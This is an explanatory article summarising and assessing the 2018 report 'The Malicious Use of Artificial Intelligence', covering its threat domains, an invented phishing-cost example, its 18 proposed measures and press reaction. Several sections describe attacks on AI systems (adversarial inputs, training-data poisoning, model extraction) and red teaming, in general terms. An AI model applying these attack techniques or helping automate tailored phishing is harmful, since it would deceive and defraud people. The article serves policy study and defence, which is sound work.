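# Policy recommendations of the Cambridge CSER report on AI misuse by criminals, terrorists and rogue states

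## What is the Cambridge report, and when was it published?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) is a 100-page report on how people might use artificial intelligence (AI) to harm others on purpose, and on what governments, researchers and companies could do about it. Its 26 authors came from 14 institutions, and four of them were at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Searches of the web and the news found no CSER report on this subject from June 2026, but the 2018 report fits the description.

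Brundage and colleagues wrote the report more than four years before ChatGPT was released. They were impressed by progress in games such as Go, in the generation of realistic faces, and in image recognition, where the best systems had gone from about 70% correct to 98% in half a decade, compared with 95% for people. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a laboratory demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, so their forecasts run to about 2023. The University of Cambridge's press announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, extended this to "the coming decade", and in it Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author and then CSER's executive director, spoke of the next five to ten years. A forecast that had failed by 2023 might still come true by 2028, so whether it counts as wrong can depend on which period is used.

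### The authors and the Oxford workshop

The astronomer Martin Rees, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Its main aim, according to its *About us* page, is to reduce the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page defines an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of the entire species. Little in the 2018 report is on that scale. It covers fraud, hacking, assassination by robot, propaganda and police surveillance, and the authors mostly set aside the prospect of machines that outdo people at everything.

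CSER was one of several partners. Seven of the authors, including the lead author Miles Brundage, belonged to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large questions about humanity's prospects and closed in April 2024. Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI, then a non-profit research company. Others worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group; the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank; and Endgame, a computer security firm. Brundage and colleagues admit that many disagreements remained among them.

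The report's Cambridge label owes much to the university's own publicity. *CSER releases ground breaking report on dangers of AI*, a notice from Cambridge's humanities research centre, CRASSH, credits CSER in its headline, though the text also names Oxford's institute. The phrase "rogue states, criminals, and terrorists" also appears in the university's announcement, while the report's overall assessment refers to criminals, terrorists and authoritarian regimes. The difference matters somewhat because "rogue state" suggests a hostile foreign power, whereas much of the report's concern about governments is about those that use AI against their own citizens.

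The project began with a workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Brundage and CSER's Shahar Avin chaired it under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. On the first day, specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks, and participants then worked in groups on possible attacks and defences. A smaller group stayed for the second day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. Brundage and Avin led the drafting and sent the text to the participants and other experts for comment, though participants did not necessarily endorse all of it. In *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, written on 28 February for the Future of Life Institute, which had partly funded the work, Cussins (2018) wrote that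 the report had been released the previous week.

### How the authors argue from AI to new threats

Brundage and colleagues loosely define malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This covers a person or organisation that uses AI, or subverts someone else's AI system, to hurt another party. It excludes accidents, indirect harms such as mass unemployment, and harms that nobody intends, such as those from a race in which competing developers neglect safety.

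The report bases its argument on general properties of AI and how each could help an attacker. In the report, an AI system is "efficient" if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and "scalable" if extra computing power or extra copies let it do the task many more times. Face recognition is both, since a developer who has built one system can run it on many camera feeds for much less than it would cost to pay people to watch them. AI software also spreads easily because researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks, and many publish their code.

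The authors infer from these properties that AI will expand existing threats. More people will be able to carry out a given attack, those who already could will be able to attack more often, and targets that were once not worth the trouble will become worth attacking.

The report also argues that autonomous weapons could make people more willing to kill. An attacker who uses one need not be at the scene or look at the victim, and may therefore feel less fear of capture and less revulsion. As evidence, the report notes that military drone operators, who still watch their targets, often develop post-traumatic stress. This is suggestive at best. It shows that killing from a distance can still trouble the killer, but not how many more people would kill if they did not have to watch.

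AI may also introduce new kinds of threats, because it can do some things that few or no people can. Few people can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, but speech synthesis was already becoming able to in 2018, and no team of pilots could choose a flight path for every drone in a large swarm. AI systems also have weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign can make a self-driving car misidentify it, even though a person would still recognize it. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Another technique, data poisoning, corrupts the data from which a system learns. If many robots run the same software, a single attack of either kind could make them all fail at once.

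Finally, Brundage and colleagues expected typical attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. They based each prediction on a property already described. For instance, they expected attacks on AI systems to become common because these systems have unsolved flaws, and because businesses and governments will install them widely.

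Most of this argument is deduction. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. Their evidence came from experiments by security researchers and a survey at the Black Hat security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year. The whole argument also assumes that adequate defences do not appear. This assumption matters a great deal because efficiency and scale help defenders too. For example, a single spam filter protects a vast number of mailboxes and improves with the data it collects from them. Brundage and colleagues do not claim to settle whether attackers or defenders will have the long-run advantage. Their argument gives good reason to expect cheaper and more frequent attempted attacks, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting how much damage they will cause.

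### A worked example: tailored phishing

A phishing message appears to come from a trustworthy source and tricks its recipient into handing over information or money, or taking some other action. In spear phishing, the attacker first researches the victim, then writes as a friend or colleague might, about things the victim cares about. Spear phishing works better, but the research takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between sending a few good messages and many bad ones.

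Suppose an attacker has 40 hours. The figures in this table are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Method | Attacker's hours per message | Messages in 40 hours | Chance that a message succeeds | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message, sent in bulk | 0.0004 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Tailored by hand | 2 | 20 | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| Tailored by machine | 0.01 | 4,000 | 1 in 10 | 400 |

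An attacker who tailors messages by hand can write only 20, so they reach fewer victims than untailored messages would, even though each is a thousand times more likely to succeed. The machine can tailor the messages with much less human labour.

The same figures show why the set of targets grows. An attack is worth making when the expected takings exceed the cost of the attacker's time, or *p* × *V* > *h* × *w*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the sum the attacker would get from a victim, *h* the hours per message and *w* the value the attacker puts on an hour. The smallest sum worth pursuing is therefore *h* × *w* ÷ *p*. If an hour is worth £20, this is £400 for a message tailored by hand and £2 for one tailored by machine, which makes almost anybody with a bank account worth targeting.

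The table favours the attacker by leaving out the price of the software and assuming that the machine's messages are as convincing as a person's. The second assumption matters less than defences do, since messages half as convincing would still produce 200 victims. A mail filter that stopped 99 of every 100 machine-written messages would cut the number of victims to four and raise the threshold to £200.

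Brundage and colleagues don't say how many hours each message takes, but they had some evidence that automation was feasible. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a fully automatic system that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests, and a high proportion of the targets clicked on the link. Brundage and colleagues also cite Russian hackers who sent tailored messages carrying malicious software to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department. That operation probably took a great deal of work, and automation could have extended it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now takes a similar general view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). It judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they pursue it.

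### Digital, physical and political security

Brundage and colleagues sort the threats into three domains. *Digital security* concerns whether data stay secret and unaltered and whether computer systems keep running. Threats in this domain include phishing and the automated search for software flaws. In one of the short fictions that illustrate the report, a criminal group adopts AI methods that large companies had used to find and fix such flaws, infects hundreds of millions of devices, and makes tens of millions of people pay €300 each to recover their data.

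*Physical security* concerns attacks on people or infrastructure in the physical world. In the report's fictional example, a cleaning robot of the same make that a ministry uses follows the ministry's own robots in from the car park. It cleans until it recognises the finance minister's face, then detonates a bomb. The report is more pessimistic about the near future here than in the digital case. A company such as Google can filter mail for a large share of the world from a few central points, but a drone can strike anywhere, and the radar, nets and lasers that might stop it are expensive. The report therefore expects a period in which attack is easier than defence outside heavily guarded sites. However, hardware is easier to control than software, and regulators could start with DJI, which held about 70% of the world market for consumer drones.

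*Political security* is a society's ability to discuss public matters truthfully, freely and productively, and to carry out just policies legitimately. Forged video, automated propaganda and surveillance all threaten it. The authors observe that many authoritarian states could already collect data on most of their citizens but could not afford to make full use of it. An AI system removes that limit if it can pick out the few relevant minutes of footage or find the likely leaders of a protest movement in a network of contacts. Political security fits the report's general argument less well than the other two domains, because the attacker is often the government, which elsewhere in the report is expected to organise the defence, and because most of the countermeasures they discuss apply only to democracies.

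The domains overlap. Hacking a car to make it crash, for example, is a digital attack with a physical result, and it may be politically motivated.

### Terms used in the debate

A *dual-use* technology can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that looks for flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or help an attacker break in, and a drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives. The authors did not simply propose that researchers avoid dangerous work, because it is often the same work that produces the benefits.

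Some of the vocabulary became common only later. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose that status as more capable ones appear. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its parameters (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves) are public. With other models, the developer keeps the parameters on its own computers and customers send in requests, an arrangement close to what Brundage and colleagues called "central access".

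*Safeguards* are measures a developer takes to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and limiting who may use a capability. Many of them depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model, so someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can remove or avoid them.

*Uplift* is the amount by which AI improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the tools that person already had. For example, if 10 in 100 novices could complete a task with a search engine, and 15 in 100 could do it with a search engine and an AI model, the uplift would be five percentage points. Uplift is hard to observe from actual crimes, because fraudsters conceal what they do and reports of AI-assisted crime often omit which model the criminal used. The British government's AI Security Institute therefore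 studies how much models can help under controlled conditions. Its paper *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* sets out a method for measuring how far text-based models can assist with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

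## What did it recommend?

Brundage and colleagues made four general recommendations and listed 18 more specific measures. They endorsed only one of the 18 outright, that AI developers should have people attack their systems to find weaknesses, and posed the other 17 as questions for further study. They explained that their work was exploratory and that they would rather draw attention to ideas worth investigating than make detailed proposals that might not be viable.

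The publicity was less cautious than the report. The University of Cambridge's announcement called the report a "clarion call for governments and corporations", and Financier Worldwide's *AI fears abound* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling it a "call-to-action for governments, institutions, and individuals". Cussins repeated the report's caveat but also suggested that policymakers might want to prohibit sales of lethal autonomous weapons, which Brundage and colleagues had not proposed. They described United Nations talks on banning or regulating such weapons, but thought a strong ban was unlikely in the near term because important states opposed it, and that arms control would probably not stop a determined terrorist.

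### The four general recommendations

Participants at the Oxford workshop worried about two problems that could reinforce each other. Policymakers who know little about AI may write bad rules for it. Researchers may avoid the subject of misuse for fear of damaging their field's reputation, reducing its funding or bringing premature regulation, which leaves policymakers uninformed.

Brundage and colleagues recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses of AI. They also wanted policymakers to avoid impeding research unless the benefits were proportionate. They cited the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, as an example of a policy that is hard to interpret and apply to machine learning. They did not say what close collaboration should involve or how to judge whether a government had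 done enough of it.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that AI researchers and engineers take the dual-use nature of their work seriously. Before deciding to work on a project, they would consider how people might use it, and if they foresaw a harmful use, they would contact people who could do something about it. For example, someone developing a method for imitating voices might warn banks that identify their customers by telephone. This is more specific than the advice to policymakers, but it depends on researchers giving up or delaying work that might advance their careers.

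Brundage and colleagues addressed their remaining recommendations to everyone in the field, including people who work on policy. One was to identify good practices in fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and adopt them where they fit. The other was to bring more kinds of people into the discussion, including civil society groups, national security experts, ethicists, businesses that put AI into their products, and the general public. They wanted to include the public because ordinary people will have to adapt their own defences, and some communities are better able to do so than others. An attacker can also use a badly protected home computer to attack somebody else, and the attack will seem to come from the computer's owner.

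Near the end of the report, the authors write that their recommendations "can and should be acted on today", but the list that follows is rather different from the original four. It includes analysing new models of openness and, where appropriate, experimenting with them. The original four do not mention this, and the authors treat it elsewhere as an open question. It is therefore hard to say exactly how strongly they favoured restrictions on publishing.

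### Learning from computer security

The report gave several reasons for starting with computer security. Hackers can do more physical damage as computers control more machines. Some had already stopped a Jeep on a busy highway, and they later found ways to make it accelerate and to steer it. A hacker who breaks into an AI system may also steal the trained model or the data behind it, such as a social network's collection of faces.

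The measure Brundage and colleagues endorsed was red teaming, in which a group of security experts or staff members, called the red team, attacks its own organisation's systems and practices within limits that prevent lasting damage. A second group, the blue team, may try to stop them. The organisation sees what a real attack might look like and can then repair whatever failed. Workshop participants considered this clearly valuable, and the report said that AI developers should use it extensively, especially in critical systems.

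Brundage and colleagues thought two kinds of red-team exercise particularly suitable. In one, people would use AI both to break into computer networks and to defend them. The closest precedent was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which teams wrote programs that attacked other systems while defending themselves. The winning program did poorly against human experts. Brundage and colleagues suggested exercises with a wider range of attacks, including ones that deceive people. Since many of the attacks they feared were still hypothetical, such exercises would help show how much skill each one required. In the other kind of exercise, the red team would try to fool an AI system with altered inputs or corrupted training data. Researchers had written many theoretical papers about such attacks, but had only just begun to test real products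 systematically.

Brundage and colleagues did not know whether red teams could find most of the serious flaws, or whether there were too many possible ways to attack a system. They also asked who should run the exercises, and how an organisation could share what it learned without helping attackers. These are large gaps in their firmest proposal, and a developer could claim to have followed it after only briefly attacking its own product.

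Red teams now also study what a criminal could do with an AI system that nobody has tampered with. Experts at Britain's AI Security Institute simulate criminals' use of AI systems to identify new methods of attack and assess how much the systems would help. This work is closer to the 2018 report's central worry, that AI would make crime cheaper, than a search for altered stop signs that fool an AI system would be.

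#### Formal verification

Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI systems could be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. Ordinary testing only shows that a system behaved properly in the cases tried. Programmers had already formally verified some complex software, including the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. For AI, the researchers wanted proofs that a system's internal processes achieve its specified goals, that an attacker cannot change those goals, and that altered inputs can deceive it only to a limited extent.

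An image classifier *f* gives each image *x* a label. One might try to prove that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most a small amount *δ*. If the image has only 28 by 28 grey pixels and *δ* is a single shade, each pixel can take up to three values, so there are up to 3<sup>784</sup> images to consider, a number with 375 digits. That is too many to test one at a time, so a proof has to cover the whole set at once. One group of researchers had found a way to check such sets for adversarial examples, but the difficulty grows very quickly with the size of the system.

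Many at the workshop doubted that formal verification would work for modern AI. Verifying computer chips looked more promising, because chipmakers had used such methods for decades. Designers also often can't specify in advance exactly what they want a system to do, and a proof can show only that the system meets its specification. Even a perfect proof would protect only against attacks on an AI system, and wouldn't stop a fraudster from using phishing software that works as intended.

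#### Coordinated disclosure

Security specialists call a flaw that is not publicly known a "zero-day", because defenders have had no days to prepare for an attack that uses it. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds such a flaw first tells the people who can fix it. The researcher and those people agree on a period for producing a patch, and the researcher publishes the finding when it ends. If the same practice were applied to AI, someone who discovered a sticker that made self-driving cars ignore stop signs would tell the manufacturers before publishing the discovery.

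It is less clear what the manufacturers would do next. Programmers can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines, but they may have to retrain an AI model, and a model that resists one attack may be less accurate or cost more to run. Brundage and colleagues asked what the equivalent of a patch would be, whom researchers should notify and how much notice to give. They also asked whether people should presume every AI system vulnerable until proven secure, which might make private warnings unnecessary.

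Disclosure also needs researchers willing to look for flaws. Critics had complained that two American laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, put security researchers at legal risk and so made some systems less secure. Disclosure schemes often protect researchers from lawsuits by the companies whose flaws they report. Some companies also pay a reward, or bounty, for reporting a flaw, and Brundage and colleagues asked whether governments or charities might pay for flaws found in free AI software that has no company behind it.

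#### Forecasting, tools and hardware

The report asked whether well-intentioned hackers could predict how advances in AI would improve cyberattacks, so that defenders had more time to prepare. It also suggested tracking AI progress and its spread more rigorously. It said little else about forecasting, although the word was in its title. Testing AI models has since become a common way to do part of this forecasting and tracking. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, an article from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlights practices including capability evaluations and incident reporting. Incident reporting was not one of the earlier report's 18 measures.

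Security tools would make some of the red team's work routine. Programmers already had software that tested their code for common errors, and Brundage and colleagues imagined similar tools for AI. One might generate deceptive inputs automatically, and another might detect when a stranger was sending a model thousands of queries to copy it. They described no particular drawback, perhaps because they said so little about who would build the tools. But an attacker could presumably use a generator of deceptive inputs too.

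*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also discussed building security features into AI chips. This had become more practical than adding them to computers in general, because developers increasingly trained and ran AI on specialised chips. A chip might refuse to release a copy of a trained model unless it deleted the original, so that the number of copies stayed the same. This could stop a thief from duplicating a dangerous model and let someone control how many copies existed. Other chips might restrict who could use them, keep records for an auditor, or stop working if somebody tampered with them.

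Secure processors cost much more than ordinary ones, and the authors knew of none developed specifically for AI. Chip manufacturers would have to act first, perhaps by adopting a reference design, and buyers would need a reason to pay the extra. A manufacturer could also secretly add a weakness for spying or sabotage. Since chips come from many countries, checking that every maker followed the same rules would be hard.

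### Sharing less, or sharing with fewer people

Brundage and colleagues valued openness in AI research because it let researchers build on each other's work, but they asked whether scientists should sometimes delay or withhold a result because criminals could use it. They worried that companies would use safety as an excuse for secrecy when their real motive was competition. They therefore wanted anyone who published less for security reasons to explain those reasons publicly, so that others could judge them. Their model was biology, where scientists were openly debating how much to reveal about experiments that make organisms more dangerous.

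#### Risk assessment before publication

Before publishing, a research group would consider what people might do with a capability if it became widely available, and then decide how much to release. It could, for example, give a vague description of what it had achieved, an outline of the program, or the full code with a trained model and instructions. Each increase in detail lets less skilled people reproduce the result. Some groups already published code without the settings needed to make it work well, and computer security researchers often published a demonstration that an attack was possible, but not a complete tool for carrying it out.

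The company Lyrebird was reportedly about to offer a service that could copy a particular person's voice. Fraudsters and propagandists could use such a service, but security researchers might also need access to test defences against it. Brundage and colleagues imagined an institution that would hold back a risky paper until defences were ready, but record who made the discovery so that the researchers still got credit.

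Restrictions slow research and reduce access for people with good intentions. This might be tolerable if they were as rare as in biotechnology, but they are common enough in computer security to require institutions that balance the interests of everyone affected. The authors also asked whether it was too early to introduce assessments, since nobody could say with confidence which capabilities criminals would want. They did not expect control of code to succeed by itself, because some researchers would not comply and a well-funded attacker could steal code that others withheld. Assessments might at least make things harder for less capable attackers.

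#### Central access licensing

Under central access licensing, customers use a company's AI system while it stays on the company's computers. The company can forbid malicious use in its terms, which gives it clear grounds for legal action. It can also limit how fast each customer uses the service, or charge for each use. Companies were already selling image recognition this way, so this measure was less new than most of the others.

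Brundage and colleagues hoped that limits of this kind could make automated spear phishing less profitable. Going by the invented figures in the earlier phishing example, a speed limit would probably do more than a charge. Each machine-tailored message costs the attacker 20p in time and one in ten succeeds, so the smallest sum worth pursuing is £2. If the company charged 50p per message, the attacker's cost would rise to 70p and the smallest sum to £7, which almost any victim could still pay. To raise that sum to £400, the figure for messages written by hand, the company would have to charge £39.80 per message, and it would lose its honest customers long before that. The charge has so little effect because the messages succeed so often. A limit of 100 messages in the attacker's 40 hours would reduce the expected victims from 400 to 10, as long as the attacker could not simply open more accounts.

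The report acknowledged criticism of an older proposal to reduce spam by requiring a small amount of computation for every email. It also raised the question of how well a provider could recognise malicious use. A request to write a friendly message to a colleague, for example, looks much the same whether or not the sender intends harm.

An attacker may also be able to rebuild the model from outside through model extraction, which involves sending a system many inputs and using the outputs to infer how it works. Limits on the number of queries might slow this down, but they would also hinder legitimate customers to some extent. Central access also fails if attackers can develop an equivalent system themselves, so its value depends on how far ahead the provider is.

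Even if it works, it gives the provider power. The provider might misuse the system, employ someone who does, or add a weakness that customers cannot detect. Some workshop participants thought concentration of power was the greatest danger from AI. Brundage and colleagues mentioned this but did not pursue it because they had limited the report to direct malicious use. This is a substantial omission because one of their proposed remedies could make the problem worse.

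#### Selective sharing

Selective sharing would give dangerous research to a group of trusted organisations. Members might need good security routines or random inspections by each other or an outside agency. Companies already exchanged information about cyberattacks through bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers. An AI version could let several organisations use a new hacking tool to find and repair flaws, while keeping the tool from criminals. If the members decided that wider release would do no harm, they would publish it.

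Such a group would have more people looking for problems than a single laboratory, though fewer than if everyone had access. Brundage and colleagues were unsure how competing companies would come to trust each other, or how to decide who could join. They left open whether every development should go through this stage or only particularly hazardous ones.

#### Lessons from other technologies

The report also recommended studying how governments and scientists had handled other dual-use technologies, such as dangerous chemicals and nuclear materials. Cryptography, the science of secret codes, was of particular interest because it resembles AI. Both consist of methods that run on ordinary computers, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them.

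Governments had tried to restrict exports of encryption and network security tools, partly through an international agreement called the Wassenaar Arrangement, and had run into difficulties. Brundage and colleagues thought governments might treat AI the same way by default, and warned that this "may well be a path we should avoid". This is one of the few specific policies they advise against, although they leave room for governments to try it very cautiously.

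### A culture of responsibility

Rules about publication depend heavily on what researchers consider normal, so Brundage and colleagues looked for ways to change those norms. Universities and employers could teach AI developers about the security and social effects of their work, which would better prepare them to decide how to design a system and how much of it to publish. The authors found no long-term research on whether such teaching changed what AI researchers later did. They also knew that students in other fields sometimes treated ethics classes as a formality, and they were unsure whether philosophers or AI researchers would make better teachers.

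Companies and research organisations could sign ethical standards. Two efforts already existed, the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles and a project by the engineering association IEEE. The authors feared that signatories might use such statements mainly to improve their image, and asked whether standards should require signatories to report on compliance. Without such a requirement, outsiders would have little way to tell whether a company followed its principles.

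Whistleblowing measures would protect employees who report that a colleague or employer is helping someone misuse AI. This could expose wrongdoing hidden from outsiders, including abuse by a company that controls access to a powerful system. Brundage and colleagues asked only what had happened with such protections elsewhere, and whether and how they might apply to AI. They did not discuss who would provide the protection, or what would happen if an employee's report revealed information useful to attackers.

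The report also called for researchers to describe AI in a more balanced way. Popular accounts tended to predict either a robot apocalypse or an age of plenty through automation, and both had obvious shortcomings. The report raised the possibility that "dual-use" might be a more useful description. It also acknowledged that a shared culture can preserve bias or discourage people who think differently.

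These measures are meant to influence the people who develop AI that criminals might use, not the criminals themselves, so none would directly stop a particular attack. The best evidence that this approach can work is in the report's historical examples. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. They promoted a moratorium on some experiments and began research into how to contain the organisms, along with a framework for regulation. Paul Berg, a leading researcher in the field, played a key role. But AI software is much easier to copy than a biology laboratory, so self-restraint by leading scientists may achieve less in AI.

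### Technical and policy solutions

#### Protecting private data

Brundage and colleagues considered two techniques that companies could use to protect the personal information on which spear phishing and personalised propaganda depend.

The first is differential privacy. Someone who can query an AI model may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data, or even recover some of the data. Differentially private methods add random noise during training to make this harder. Formally, a method *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results *S*,

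P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*).

A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. If *ε* is 0.1, including your record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so the result reveals little about you. The noise usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, and a company may not accept that unless customers or regulators give it a reason to.

The other technique, secure multi-party computation, lets several people calculate something together without showing each other their data. Suppose three people want to count their yes votes. Each writes 1 for yes or 0 for no, and splits it into three random-looking numbers that add up to the vote, such as 58 − 91 + 34 = 1. Each person keeps one of these numbers and gives one to each of the others. Everyone then announces the sum of the three numbers they hold, and those sums add up to the number of yes votes. Hospitals could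 use more complex versions to help train a medical model without handing over patients' records. But the method can take a hundred or more times as much computing, so it suits simple calculations or very sensitive data.

Brundage and colleagues suggested that it could also make surveillance less intrusive, since a system could look for suspicious faces without anyone collecting all the footage. This would mainly help people whose government wanted to limit its own powers. Neither technique would hide public posts, which were all the automatic phishing system on Twitter had needed.

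#### AI for public security

The authors asked whether AI-based defences could be distributed widely enough to give defenders an advantage. An AI system might, for instance, rewrite old software so that each part had only the permissions it needed. A hacker who took control of one part could then do less damage.

Large organisations would probably buy good defences. Small businesses, poorer states and individuals were less likely to, so Brundage and colleagues thought these groups would need protection that was low-priced or built into common products. Technology giants could provide it, as they did with spam filters, but their customers would become more dependent on them. Non-profits could also help, as Mozilla had with its Firefox browser. Governments had released a few security tools, but rivalry between states often discouraged them from sharing.

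A widely distributed defence can also do harm on a large scale. In the report's fictional ransom story, defenders finally stop the outbreak by having computers break into infected machines and remove the malicious software. This permanently disables millions more devices and contributes to heating and lighting failures around the world.

#### Monitoring computing power and other resources

Inspectors already monitored nuclear material and chemical plants to check compliance with weapons agreements. Brundage and colleagues asked whether anyone could similarly monitor the inputs to AI development, such as computer hardware, skilled people, code or data. Hardware was the obvious candidate, and a public or partly public database could record where the world's computing power was. The database would help to show who might be able to conduct large AI-assisted cyberattacks, and would be useful if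 governments later decided to limit what people could do with the hardware.

However, companies and governments kept the best information secret. Video game consoles made up a large share of the world's computing power but had little role in AI, so a simple total could be misleading. Publishing the figures might even encourage countries to compete for the most computing power.

#### Legislation

Here the authors mostly posed questions for lawmakers. They asked whether the law should treat poisoning an AI system's data, or deceiving the system with altered inputs, like hacking. If it did, prosecutors could charge someone who caused a crash by altering a road sign in a way that fooled a car's AI system. But the law would also need to distinguish such attacks from related legal practices, such as designing a web page to rank highly in search results.

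Brundage and colleagues also listed a possible "Blade Runner law", named after the film in which detectives hunt artificial humans. It would require automated systems to identify themselves as such when they deal with people online or by telephone. This could improve political security, since operators of automated accounts can make an opinion look more popular than it is. Honest companies could easily comply, but a foreign propagandist would probably ignore the law, and police would have to find out who was responsible before they could enforce it.

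Brundage and colleagues also asked whether developers should be liable when someone else uses their AI to commit a crime, or whether the law should explicitly exempt them, but did not choose between the two. Liability could give developers a reason to prevent misuse, and the report describes why they may need one. When hackers use thousands of badly protected household devices to overwhelm a website, the website's owner suffers but cannot make the devices safer, and the companies that could do so bear little of the cost. Brundage and colleagues concluded that regulation might be needed to change these incentives, but did not propose any specific rules.

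### Who was supposed to act, and how firm was the advice?

The authors often did not say who should carry out a measure. The middle column below therefore shows whose cooperation it would mainly require.

| Measure | Main actors | How firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Work together on misuse | Policymakers and researchers | Recommended |
| Take dual use seriously | Researchers and engineers | Recommended |
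| Borrow good practice from other fields | AI and policy specialists | Recommended |
| Include more kinds of people | AI and policy specialists | Recommended |
| Red teaming | AI developers | Recommended |
| Formal verification | Researchers and chip makers | Question, with doubts |
| Coordinated disclosure | Researchers and developers | Question, but "vital" elsewhere |
| Capability forecasting | Security researchers | Question |
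| Security tools | Researchers and software makers | Question |
| Secure hardware | Chip makers | Question |
| Risk assessment before publication | Researchers and their institutions | Question, but "vital" elsewhere |
| Central access licensing | AI companies | Question |
| Selective sharing | AI and security organisations | Question |
| Lessons from other technologies | Policy researchers | Question, with a warning about export controls |
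| Education | Universities and employers | Question |
| Ethical standards | Companies and research organisations | Question |
| Whistleblowing measures | Lawmakers and employers | Question |
| Balanced public narratives | Researchers | Question |
| Privacy protection | Companies and governments | Question |
| AI for public security | Companies, non-profits and governments | Question |
| Monitoring of resources | Governments | Question |
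| Legislation | Lawmakers and regulators | Question |

In discussing the long-term contest between attackers and defenders, the report says that coordinated disclosure, risk assessment before publication and a strong ethical culture would be "vital" if governments and large companies were the first to obtain good defences. This is much firmer than its treatment of the same measures as subjects for research, but it depends on that forecast.

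Less of the detailed advice was aimed at governments than the announcement's appeal to "governments and corporations" might suggest. Of the 18 measures, only monitoring and legislation depend mainly on governments, though they would also have a part in several others. Brundage and colleagues noted that much of their discussion concerned what AI researchers and practitioners could do. Companies could act on more of the advice than governments could, since they could start red teaming or limit access to a product without waiting for a new law. But none of the four general recommendations named companies as its main audience.

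The 18 measures are also better suited to some threats than others. They offer little help against the scenario in which a robot kills a finance minister. The more relevant ideas are in the report's chapter on physical security. They include making manufacturers harden robots against tampering, restricting sales of potentially lethal drones much as governments restrict guns, and programming drones to stay out of certain areas. The authors also point out that an attacker needs explosives as well as a robot, and that developed countries already have reasonably effective controls on explosives.

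## How did policymakers and commentators respond?

British and American officials cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* within months of its release, but for its account of the threats rather than its advice. Early press stories mostly repeated its warnings. The largest claims about its influence come from its authors and Cambridge.

### Press coverage in February 2018

RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, covered the report on 21 February in *AI could be exploited by criminals, terrorists, experts warn*. The story listed automated hacking, imitated voices, fake videos and hijacked drones, and quoted only Ó hÉigeartaigh. It mentioned several proposals, such as a culture of responsibility and new models of openness, without explaining what they would involve.

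RTÉ reported that the study looked a decade ahead, as the university's announcement had. A news agency story in the insurance magazine Carrier Management correctly gave the period as five years, but wrongly said the report recommended regulating AI as a dual-use military and commercial technology. Brundage and colleagues had asked researchers to take dual use seriously, and had warned against copying the export controls on encryption.

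In the same story, Brundage said, "We ultimately ended up with a lot more questions than answers." This is a fair description, since the report posed 17 of its 18 measures as questions. It fits less well with Ó hÉigeartaigh's "call-to-action", because questions are hard to act on.

The story also described a prediction that had partly come true while the report was being written. The report suggested that propagandists might use AI to make realistic fake recordings of public officials. In late 2017, pornographic "deepfakes" began to appear online, in which AI had put celebrities' faces on other people's bodies. Jack Clark of OpenAI, a co-author, said that nothing about deepfakes suggested that propagandists couldn't use them too. The videos were good evidence that people would misuse the technique once it became easy to use, but they weren't evidence that a fake video of a politician would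 change anybody's vote.

Other comments came from organisations that had helped to produce the report, so they don't count as independent support. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which released the report jointly with the universities and other partners, was particularly worried that computers were inherently insecure and therefore a poor platform for machine learning systems that make important decisions. Its chief computer scientist, Peter Eckersley, told E-Commerce Times that he expected algorithms to become very good at manipulating people, and that individuals and societies would need "immune systems" against them. Few of the 18 measures would help with that. The closest is probably the law requiring automated accounts to identify themselves.

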